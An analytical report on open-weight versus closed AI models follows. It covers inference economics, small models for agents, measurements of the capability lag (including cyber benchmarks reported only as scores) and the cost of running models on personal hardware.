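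Closed labs stay ahead of this process by making models that can do new and more valuable tasks. A task might earn a lab high margins for some months, until an open model can do it and the price collapses. The balance between closed and open models depends on how fast new tasks appear, how long open models take to learn them, and how buyers behave. Lambert says that companies often set up an open model once it performs well enough and then never replace it, in which case a better closed model would not win them back.

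Competition between hosts also weakens one reason for owning hardware. A firm considering buying a server has to compare its cost with the price charged by a host whose chips are busy all day, and that price may be very low. Open models could therefore become widely used while still running mostly in the cloud. In the June Interconnects essay, Lambert forecasts that open models will account for a steadily rising share of inference on the clouds of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and at newer hosts such as Together and Fireworks.

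Many of the reasons for local AI are unrelated to price. A local model can work offline, keep sensitive data on site, and protect the user against the provider. Vipra and Korinek point out that a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, which could ruin a business built on its model, and has a motive to do so if it enters the customer's market. They also suspected in 2023 that some chatbots and APIs were priced below cost. Interconnects describes mass subsidies for tokens in 2026, so customers who compare the cost of a server with today's API prices may underestimate what they will later pay for API access.

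For buyers with these concerns, the extra cost of their own machine works like an insurance premium. The firm in the table would produce about 1.8 billion tokens a month and pay roughly $1,300 more than the cloud provider's cost for the same number. A hospital might gladly pay that, although it would probably spend more on the salary of someone to look after the machine.

Governments have similar reasons. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert predicts that every wealthy country will come to see AI as necessary for national security, and that open models will probably be the only way to start a national effort. A government with this view may fund a data centre that makes no commercial sense. The data centre would reduce the country's dependence on American labs, but residents would still use a central service.

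### Small models for repetitive work

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, argues that much AI work doesn't need a large model. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The argument is about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a job in many steps. Most of the steps are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing a tool or extracting a date from an invoice. Other software processes the model's answers, so they must be in exactly the right format. Broader abilities give a model no advantage in these steps, and a model trained on a single format may make fewer mistakes.

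The paper sets out a procedure for switching. A company records the calls its agent makes to a large model, removes sensitive data and groups the calls into recurring tasks. It then fine-tunes a small model for each task and repeats the process as new data comes in. For each task, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough, and fine-tuning can take just a few hours on a graphics chip. The company uses data from its own use of AI to improve its models, much as the closed labs do.

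According to the paper, serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. That is close to the ratio of their sizes, so the saving should be smaller against a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters. As evidence that small models are capable, the paper cites results such as Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beating GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at using tools. Many of these results come from the small models' own developers, and the large models in the comparison are now long out of date.

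Critics object that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks, because it understands language better. The NVIDIA researchers reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. This seems right for processing invoices, but it is less convincing for jobs where nobody knows in advance which step will be hard.

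A stronger objection is that central services can be cheaper even when their models are larger. A specialised model attracts fewer requests than a general one, so it is harder to keep its hardware busy, and someone has to maintain it. The paper accepts this as a valid view and says "the jury is still out". *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* measured a cost penalty for a nearly idle chip that was about as large as the whole saving from using a small model. A firm that gave each small model its own data-centre chip could therefore easily lose that saving. It might avoid this by running the models on computers it already has, or by sharing one base model between many tasks with a small add-on for each, as Lambert suggests.

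Lambert also reports that several companies building agents have asked for small, specialised open models, but that good ones are missing. Existing small models tend to be strong at some tasks and weak at others, and there are few public recipes for adapting them to a company's own work. So there is demand for what the NVIDIA paper describes, but there was little supply in early 2026.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that recommends small models as the default, reserves large ones for difficult multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgements and the synthesis of long texts. Those cases could account for most of the spending. If an agent sends 90 calls to a small model at 1 cent each and 10 to a large model at 20 cents each, it spends 90 cents on the small model and $2 on the large one. The large model's provider then receives 69 percent of the spending for 10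 percent of the calls. A forecast that small models will handle "most" AI work can therefore come true without greatly reducing the labs' revenue.

### Lambert's mixed forecast

Lambert accepts much of the argument on both sides and expects the market to divide by type of work. In the Interconnects bets, Lambert predicts that closed labs will win the market for assistants, where one person constantly brings new problems. In Lambert's experience, closed models are more robust than open models with similar test scores, and existing tests measure this poorly. Lambert expects open models to gain share in repetitive automation, where a company can check once that a model does the job and then run it millions of times.

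In the June Interconnects essay, Lambert expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth roughly $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years, and the leading closed labs to form an oligopoly like that of today's cloud companies. The total value created around open models would be far greater, but many hosts, toolmakers and users would share it at low margins. Lambert also expects open developers to eventually stop chasing the closed labs' benchmark scores, either because they can't afford to continue or because customers want cheap models for particular jobs.

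The bets describe the race as largely a matter of how long labs can fund their work. They predict that Chinese open-weight labs will run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later. They also predict that American open models will slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. The dates make these forecasts useful, but "funding difficulties" would need a definition before anyone could score them.

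Lambert is much less definite about models that run on people's own machines. In the bets, he describes local and personal agents as a large and mostly ignored market, "dark matter" that could greatly affect the balance between open and closed models. He gives no figure for the market's size, and this use would not appear in API statistics.

### Central points in local AI

People who run a model at home still depend on large companies in some ways. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) is a study of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. Georgi Gerganov began the project in March 2023 as an alternative to the cloud, and Lee and colleagues analysed the 7,681 code changes it accepted over the next three years.

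In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main online registry of open models. Hugging Face engineers had already helped build the scripts that convert models from the registry into the format llama.cpp reads, and a feature that downloads them directly. A user may do all the computing at home and still depend on Hugging Face to find, convert and load a model.

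Hardware companies have influence too. NVIDIA's share of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is meant to work on any maker's graphics chip, rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One of its contributions uses a feature that only NVIDIA's hardware has. Over the life of the project, individual contributors' share of all changes fell from about 65 to 30 percent. The companies that release models made only 6.7 percent of the changes that concern particular models, so a new model may not run locally until the core team or a volunteer adds support for it.

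Lee and colleagues call this "capture", which seems a little strong. Counts of code changes measure effort, and a company can do a lot of work on a project without controlling it. Llama.cpp's licence lets anyone copy the code and develop it separately, and a model already downloaded will keep working whatever Hugging Face does. An API provider has much more power, because it can withdraw a model from everyone at once. Local AI also has more competition between chip makers. AMD, Apple, Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm have little or no share of the cloud market for AI chips, but llama.cpp supports hardware from all of them.

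### Where the two sides part

Forecasters do not dispute most of the calculations above. They reach different conclusions mainly because they disagree about whether larger models will remain worth their cost, whether buyers will keep paying for the best model, and who will pay for open releases.

The evidence on scale so far does not fit either side's argument well. Closed labs have much more computing power, yet the Interconnects bets describe it as surprising that their lead over open models did not grow in late 2025 and early 2026. Lambert suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of computing power. If so, each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, and a lab with ten times its rival's budget is ahead by only one such improvement. Scale would keep improving models, but using it to stay ahead would become more and more expensive. The feedback loop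 that Korinek and Vipra describe could change this if better models speed up research enough to outweigh the rising cost. Lambert thinks that claims of an unbeatable advantage from self-improving AI are exaggerated. This is probably the most important disagreement, since a strong feedback loop would make most of the other arguments irrelevant for the most advanced models.

Coding is the best test of what buyers will pay for, because the labs have earned their largest premium there. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If programmers stay with closed models, this will support Lambert's view that professionals won't settle for models that are merely good enough. If they leave in large numbers, the labs will have to recover their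 training costs from newer tasks, with less time before open models catch up.

Open releases need a sponsor because a developer that gives its model away can't charge for every use of it. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and that its first model was too weak to compete in any other way. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* in November 2026 that open models help NVIDIA avoid depending on a few large buyers who might design their own chips. Lambert added that the resignation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a major setback for American open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points to likely state support for Chinese labs, though outsiders can't measure its extent.

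The same essay argues that if reports of distillation are true, closed labs are unintentionally paying much of the cost of open models. The Interconnects bets treat distillation as helpful but not decisive, and predict that new sponsors will appear as governments and companies grow wary of relying on a single provider. If no new sponsors appear, the models already released will still do today's tasks cheaply, but buyers will need the closed labs for anything those models can't do.

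## The lag between open and closed models

A closed lab's ability to charge a premium for a new capability depends partly on how soon an open-weight model matches it. The LEAP experts' median forecasts implied a lag of about two years. Researchers have measured much shorter lags, mostly two to ten months for the best open models of 2025 and 2026, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they measure the lag. These figures cover open models of any size, and those small enough to run on one consumer machine are further behind.

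### Counting the days

To find a lag, take an open-weight model's score, find the first day on which a closed model scored at least as high, and subtract:

lag = chosen date − first date a closed model reached the score

The lag can be measured as of the day the open model's weights came out or as of today. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated both for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, scored 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323.

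| Open model | Closed model that got there first | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights out 4 November) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (weights out 1 December) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Lag at release measures how quickly a developer caught up, while lag today measures the age of the closed technology that users of open models can now match. Lag today grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July. If no other open model overtook it on this index, the lag had grown to 194 days by 3 November. K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days the next day, so accurate reports of the lag from that week could differ by more than four months.

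The average lag also depends on how often new models come out. Suppose open developers always release 70 days behind and bring out a new best model every 100 days. The current lag then climbs from 70 to 170 days between releases, averaging 120. If they released every 50 days instead, the average would fall to 95 days, although each new model would still come out 70 days behind. Anyone who writes a prediction-market question about "the lag" has to say which of these quantities will settle it.

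### One scale for changing tests

Measuring lags over several years requires scores that stay comparable, and ordinary leaderboards don't provide them. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. The newsletter writer datamager (2026) noticed that its top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the best models had clearly improved. Artificial Analysis had added harder tests because models were nearing full marks on the old ones.

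Designers of school exams solved this problem long ago with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a simple version to evaluate the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. AI models take the place of students, and the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

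chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a new test is so hard that every model scores 15 percent, the method rates the test as difficult and leaves its estimates of the models' abilities roughly unchanged. It uses the scores of models that took both old and new tests to put the tests on a common scale.

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method of this kind that can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The method makes no assumption about how fast abilities grow, because such an assumption would partly determine the size of the lag in advance.

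On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460 ÷ 200)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time (1 ÷ 13.5).

### Why Epoch AI's four months could be six

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

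Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, for 1 January to 28 May 2026. It describes this as slightly larger than the earlier figure. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier confidence interval includes four months and Epoch AI averaged across scores in 2025 but across days in 2026.

Both estimates count a statistical near-tie as a match. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated every model's score. If the open model beat a closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as caught up. This favors open models, because a lag counts only when the closed model is clearly ahead. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

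Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, shows how much the estimated lag could vary. It scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November 2025, so by score alone Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind. But its uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error affects all models alike, which is why Epoch AI compares them in pairs within each sample. Even so, the index shows only roughly which closed model an open one has matched.

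### Public tests and private ones

The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than the treatment of ties does. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to pass each threshold score after a closed model first passed it. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

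The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Poor hosting may also explain some of it. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models so that their questions stay secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score.

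CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a similar pattern without relying on outside hosts. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was roughly level with closed models about two months old. On CAISI's own set of nine benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97 percent to 92 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but lost to it by 60 percent to 44 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

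CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers it controlled, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results as a check, and committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores. But it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, so it helps that the 17-benchmark analysis supports the same general conclusion.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat shorter lag for the next leading open model. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. It scored 42 percent on PortBench, below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

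CAISI's charts compare China with the United States, which is different from comparing open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is about twice its estimate of the lag between open and closed models over much of the same period. Part of the reason must be that Meta's Llama models were both American and open. Among open models, China was ahead by December 2026, when the leading Chinese model was 84 days ahead of the leading American one in Raschka's figures.

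### Cybersecurity

The lag also varies by subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, reported in July 2026 that recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, task length accounts for much of the 4-to-7-month range. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

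AISI warned that this result could not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 provided an early test later in July. Moonshot opened it as a paid service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, and the two governments' institutes tested it between those dates. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, so one might have expected K3 to come close on hacking too.

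UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In the network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

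Epoch AI's research overview *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. Epoch AI had gathered about fifteen benchmarks to measure cyber ability, most of which test how well models build working attacks. This estimate overlaps with AISI's earlier range and comes from different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap widened again over the summer. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

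The K3 results point to a weakness in measuring the gap in months. This measure leaves out what closed labs released during that time. A four-month lag might mean that the open model scores slightly worse, or that it can't do something closed models have only just gained the ability to do.

### Task length

Mozilla took a different approach, using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task a model can finish. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and METR reports the point at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The lag is the time that closed models needed to grow by that factor:

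lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla's estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's four months, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two estimates imply quite different gaps in ability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, an average gap of 8 points would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long, well above Mozilla's figure of 1.74. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's.

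### Comparing models within an era

Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use a separate set of tests for each. They time how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. They reject the idea of a single continuous trend and argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, because people design it to separate the models of the day and lose interest once labs have trained models to get top scores.

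In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to a revised version of DeepSeek R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, and they call the pattern remarkably consistent.

That seems too strong, because three eras give only two ratios, and 6 months is about 70 percent of 8.5, not half. The measure also stops when an open model matches the era's first leader, and closed labs may have released better models long before then. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

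The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. In Raschka's figures, the original DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, exactly the time since o1-preview came out. In the SemiAnalysis tests, it was still 12.1 points short of o1-preview, and only the revised version four months later closed the gap. DeepSeek therefore took 4.3 months to catch up with o1-preview in Raschka's figures and 8.5 months in the SemiAnalysis tests.

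The division into eras is more useful for explaining why the gap opens and closes. A closed lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and then other labs work out what it did and copy it, sometimes using distillation. If this is right, an average of past lags will be least reliable just after a breakthrough, when people most want to know how long the lead will last.

### A zero lag by 3 December

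In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, a company that sells inference, extrapolated the lag between open and closed models in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. For each date, Dborin took the best open model's score on the Intelligence Index and measured how much earlier a closed model had reached it. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

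The headline was partly a joke, and Dborin's next analysis undermined it. Dborin repeated the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks Artificial Analysis reports, then averaged the lags. The line through those averages was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

Raschka's post gives a lag of 93 days on the day of the forecast, with the best open model 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The straight line to zero therefore underestimated the lag by about three months, while the flat line overestimated it by a little under two months.

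This is an inexact test of both forecasts. Dborin's straight line used the Intelligence Index, whose tests Artificial Analysis has since changed, while Raschka used the Progress Index. The flat line is an average of 18 lags, which can differ from the lag on an average score. The result also depends on the date, because the lag on Raschka's index would have been about 194 days a month earlier if K3 was still the best open model. The flat line would then have been too low instead of too high, but still much closer to the actual lag than zero.

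Results on the separate benchmarks may explain why the straight line failed. On coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. That fall could lower the lag on the overall index, but it could not happen again because only a month or two remained. Copying also takes some time, so developers who catch up mainly by copying can shorten the lag but not eliminate it. The lag could reach zero only if an open developer were the first to make some advance or closed labs slowed down.

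Doubleword has a commercial reason to encourage interest in open models, but Dborin's more careful calculation went against the exciting headline and was the better forecast.

People could easily make the same mistake with other data. Mozilla's doubling times imply that open models gain about 0.075 doublings a month on closed ones (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5). If both fitted growth rates stayed the same, open models would close the current gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months, but Mozilla doesn't make this forecast.

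The gap narrowed somewhat in 2026. datamager used item response theory to rebuild the Artificial Analysis scores on a continuous scale, and found that open models reached GPT-5's level in January, about five months late. By the summer, Kimi K3 scored 1846, against 1900 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the smallest gap since the series began in 2023. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot AI's lag at release also fell, from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Llama 3.1-405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, and the lag at release had nearly doubled by the time of DeepSeek R1, so two good releases in a row are weak evidence of a trend.

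### Beyond the benchmarks

Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, so by that measure the lag behind Fable 5 was already zero. But Cloutier and colleagues write that their own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Mozilla's comparison suggests that the gap depends on the task. K3 was almost level with the best closed model on command-line tasks (88.3 against 88.8) and led a ranking for building web pages. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, that means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. Some open models are also weak on long documents. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token text, the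 closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

The published lags also start from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, although its developer may have had it for months. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out this limit. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would then put Amazon's Ergo 291 days behind instead of 177. This overstates the difference somewhat, because Amazon must also have had Ergo for a while before publishing it. For GPT-4, the wait between training and release was 218 days. If a lab kept its best model for internal use, the published lag would not include that model, however far ahead it was.

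Even if the lag is short, developers may not deploy open models. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Only 17 percent of respondents named inadequate performance as a challenge, while 27 percent named infrastructure costs and 24 percent named maintenance and updates, two problems that a better open model would do little to solve.

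## Tests of models on hardware people own

The best open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, but most are far too big for a personal computer. Whether work could move off the cloud depends largely on smaller models that fit. Researchers have tested these on phones, gaming graphics cards, laptops and desktop workstations. One firm also replaced a cloud coding agent with an open model on its own servers for four weeks.

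### One gaming card and one laptop

Epoch AI found that open models running on a single gaming graphics card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B released on 29 July 2025 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the time. The first closed model in the data to score that high was OpenAI's o3-mini, 180 days earlier. On the other three measures (two exams and a leaderboard based on users' votes), OpenAI's o1 had reached the Qwen model's level 236 days earlier.

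Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The data also end in August 2025.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, covers a longer period. For each of five dates, it identifies the highest-scoring open-weight model that fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro and produced at least 5 tokens a second. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. On a fixed version of the Intelligence Index, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash).

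Most of the rise came in two jumps. Until 2025 the best choice was a model with about 70 billion parameters, all of them active. The laptop had to read about 40 GB of weights for every token, which limited it to roughly 8 to 12 tokens a second. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model with only 5.1 billion active parameters. It ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second and raised the score from 14 to 33. The laptop could already hold a model of that size, but a conventional one would have been too slow.

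The second jump, in April 2026, came partly from extreme compression. A volunteer's version of DeepSeek V4 Flash stores the model's 284 billion parameters in 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits each. Better training mattered at least as much. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up only 15 GB, so it would also fit on a gaming card.

These scores are for the uncompressed models, which Artificial Analysis tests on servers. The article estimates that compression to 4 bits lowers scores by 1 to 3 points, and that DeepSeek's heavier compression lowers them slightly more. Qwen may therefore be the better of the two on a laptop.

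The article describes the rise as a doubling every 10.7 months and forecasts a score of roughly 75 by May 2027. Another year at that rate would give 102, which is above the maximum score, while a straight line through the first and last scores would give about 66. The doubling rate is best ignored, because a model that averages 40 across the tests isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that averages 20.

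### A million single questions

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested local models on questions people had really asked in *Intelligence per Watt*, which first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. The query set combines 500,000 ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two difficult exams. Each query is a single question with a single answer. The researchers removed chat prompts that were not in English or were longer than 32,000 characters.

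The tests covered more than 20 local models, including models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Granite 4.0 and gpt-oss families. The chips ranged from workstation cards and Apple's M4 Max to data-centre processors from NVIDIA, AMD and SambaNova. A model counted as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. This definition includes gpt-oss-120B, which needs far more memory than most people's computers have.

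For the reasoning and exam questions, a model had to give the correct answer. For the chat prompts, an AI judge compared its reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large, strong open model from 2025, and a win or a tie counted as a success. This is easier than matching the best closed model.

The study's main metric divides accuracy by power:

intelligence per watt = share of queries answered successfully ÷ average power in watts

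Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied it to the best local model and chip of each year. The power column below follows from their other figures.

| Year | Model | Machine and memory | Success rate | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000, 24 GB | 23.2% | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada, 48 GB | 48.7% | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB | 71.3% | 171 W |

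Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. The success rate rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, and power fell by a factor of 1.7, so better answers account for most of the gain. But the higher success rate partly reflects a machine with five times the memory. The 2025 model takes up 63 GB and would not have fitted on either of the earlier cards.

### Why 89 percent and 71 percent are both reported

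The study's headline figure is that local models can answer 88.7 percent of the queries, but the researchers counted a query as answered if any of the 20-odd local models got it right. One model, gpt-oss-120B, answered 71.3 percent by itself. A user could reach 88.7 percent only with all of those models installed and a perfect method of choosing between them before seeing the answers.

Counting this way also gives credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Real models do better than chance and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck matters less in practice, but it probably explains some of the gain on the exams. On the harder exam, gpt-oss-120B scored 51.5 percent, while the pool of local models scored at least 77 percent.

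The pool beat the cloud models on three of the four query sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to a selection effect, because they chose from more than 20 local models and only three cloud ones. The comparison seems even more lopsided than that, because the pool was apparently compared with one cloud model at a time. The cloud scores on those three sets are identical to the scores of the best single cloud model.

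The paper also gives two figures for the share of reasoning questions that at least one local model solved, 88.3 percent in the main results and 63.0 percent in an appendix table. The difference is unexplained, but may be because the table covers fewer models. For someone with one machine and one model, the 71 percent average is more useful, though success varied widely by task. The best local model succeeded on 88.9 percent of chat prompts and 64.9 percent of reasoning questions.

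### What routing saves

People can use both local and cloud models with a router, a program that sends easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, using four small models on Apple's M4 Max and Qwen3-235B on an NVIDIA H200 in a data centre. They compared each router they tested with sending every query to the large model.

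| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

In this simulation, the imperfect routers send every misrouted query to the large model, which wastes energy but doesn't harm the answer. A real router would sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user would get a worse answer.

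The savings are also weak evidence for moving work to people's own machines. The researchers acknowledge that the savings come mainly from using smaller models, not from any advantage of local hardware. The cost figures use the prices that online hosts charge for the small models. A cloud company could run the same router inside its data centre and would probably save more energy. Running Qwen3-8B, NVIDIA's B200 gets about 28 times as many correct answers per unit of energy when processing 64 queries at a time as the M4 Max does when processing one.

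### Personal agents and the 800-fold cost gap

Much of the same Stanford group later tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, open-source agents that handle email, calendars, research and coding. These agents normally send nearly every request to a closed model in the cloud. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B and changed nothing else. OpenClaw's score on a set of 23 everyday tasks fell from 96.0 to 62.3 percent.

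Scores fell partly because the assistant's instructions and tool descriptions suited Claude. The researchers built OpenJarvis, a system that can adjust these parts separately. With a better set-up, the same small model's score recovered to 88.4 percent. On GAIA, a harder set of research questions, it recovered only from 19.2 to 41.5 percent, compared with 58.0 for the original. Swapping models without changing the set-up therefore makes local AI look worse than it is, but a good set-up can't fully make up for a small model's limits.

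Across eight benchmarks, the best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3 percent, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 83.5 but ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This average gives a benchmark of 15 tasks the same weight as one of 100. If all 508 tasks count equally, the local model scores about 82.5 percent and Claude 87.3, which widens the gap from 3.2 points to nearly 5. Claude's biggest lead was in competitive programming, where it scored 93.9 percent and the local model scored 78.6.

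Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the local model was about 800 times cheaper, at roughly 0.001 cents per query compared with 0.9 cents for Claude. These figures include only fees paid to outside services. The researchers count local inference as free and account for the computer and its electricity separately.

Electricity removes most of the advantage. On a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory, Qwen3.5-122B used 10,834 joules per query, or 0.003 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $0.00045, so the local model is about 20 times cheaper instead of 800. The Mac also costs $3,499, and the time needed to recover that is

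break-even time = hardware cost ÷ monthly saving

At 100 queries a day, the Claude bill would be $27 a month and the electricity $1.35. The Mac would save $25.65 a month and take 136 months, or more than 11 years, to pay for itself. At 1,000 queries a day, it would take about 14 months.

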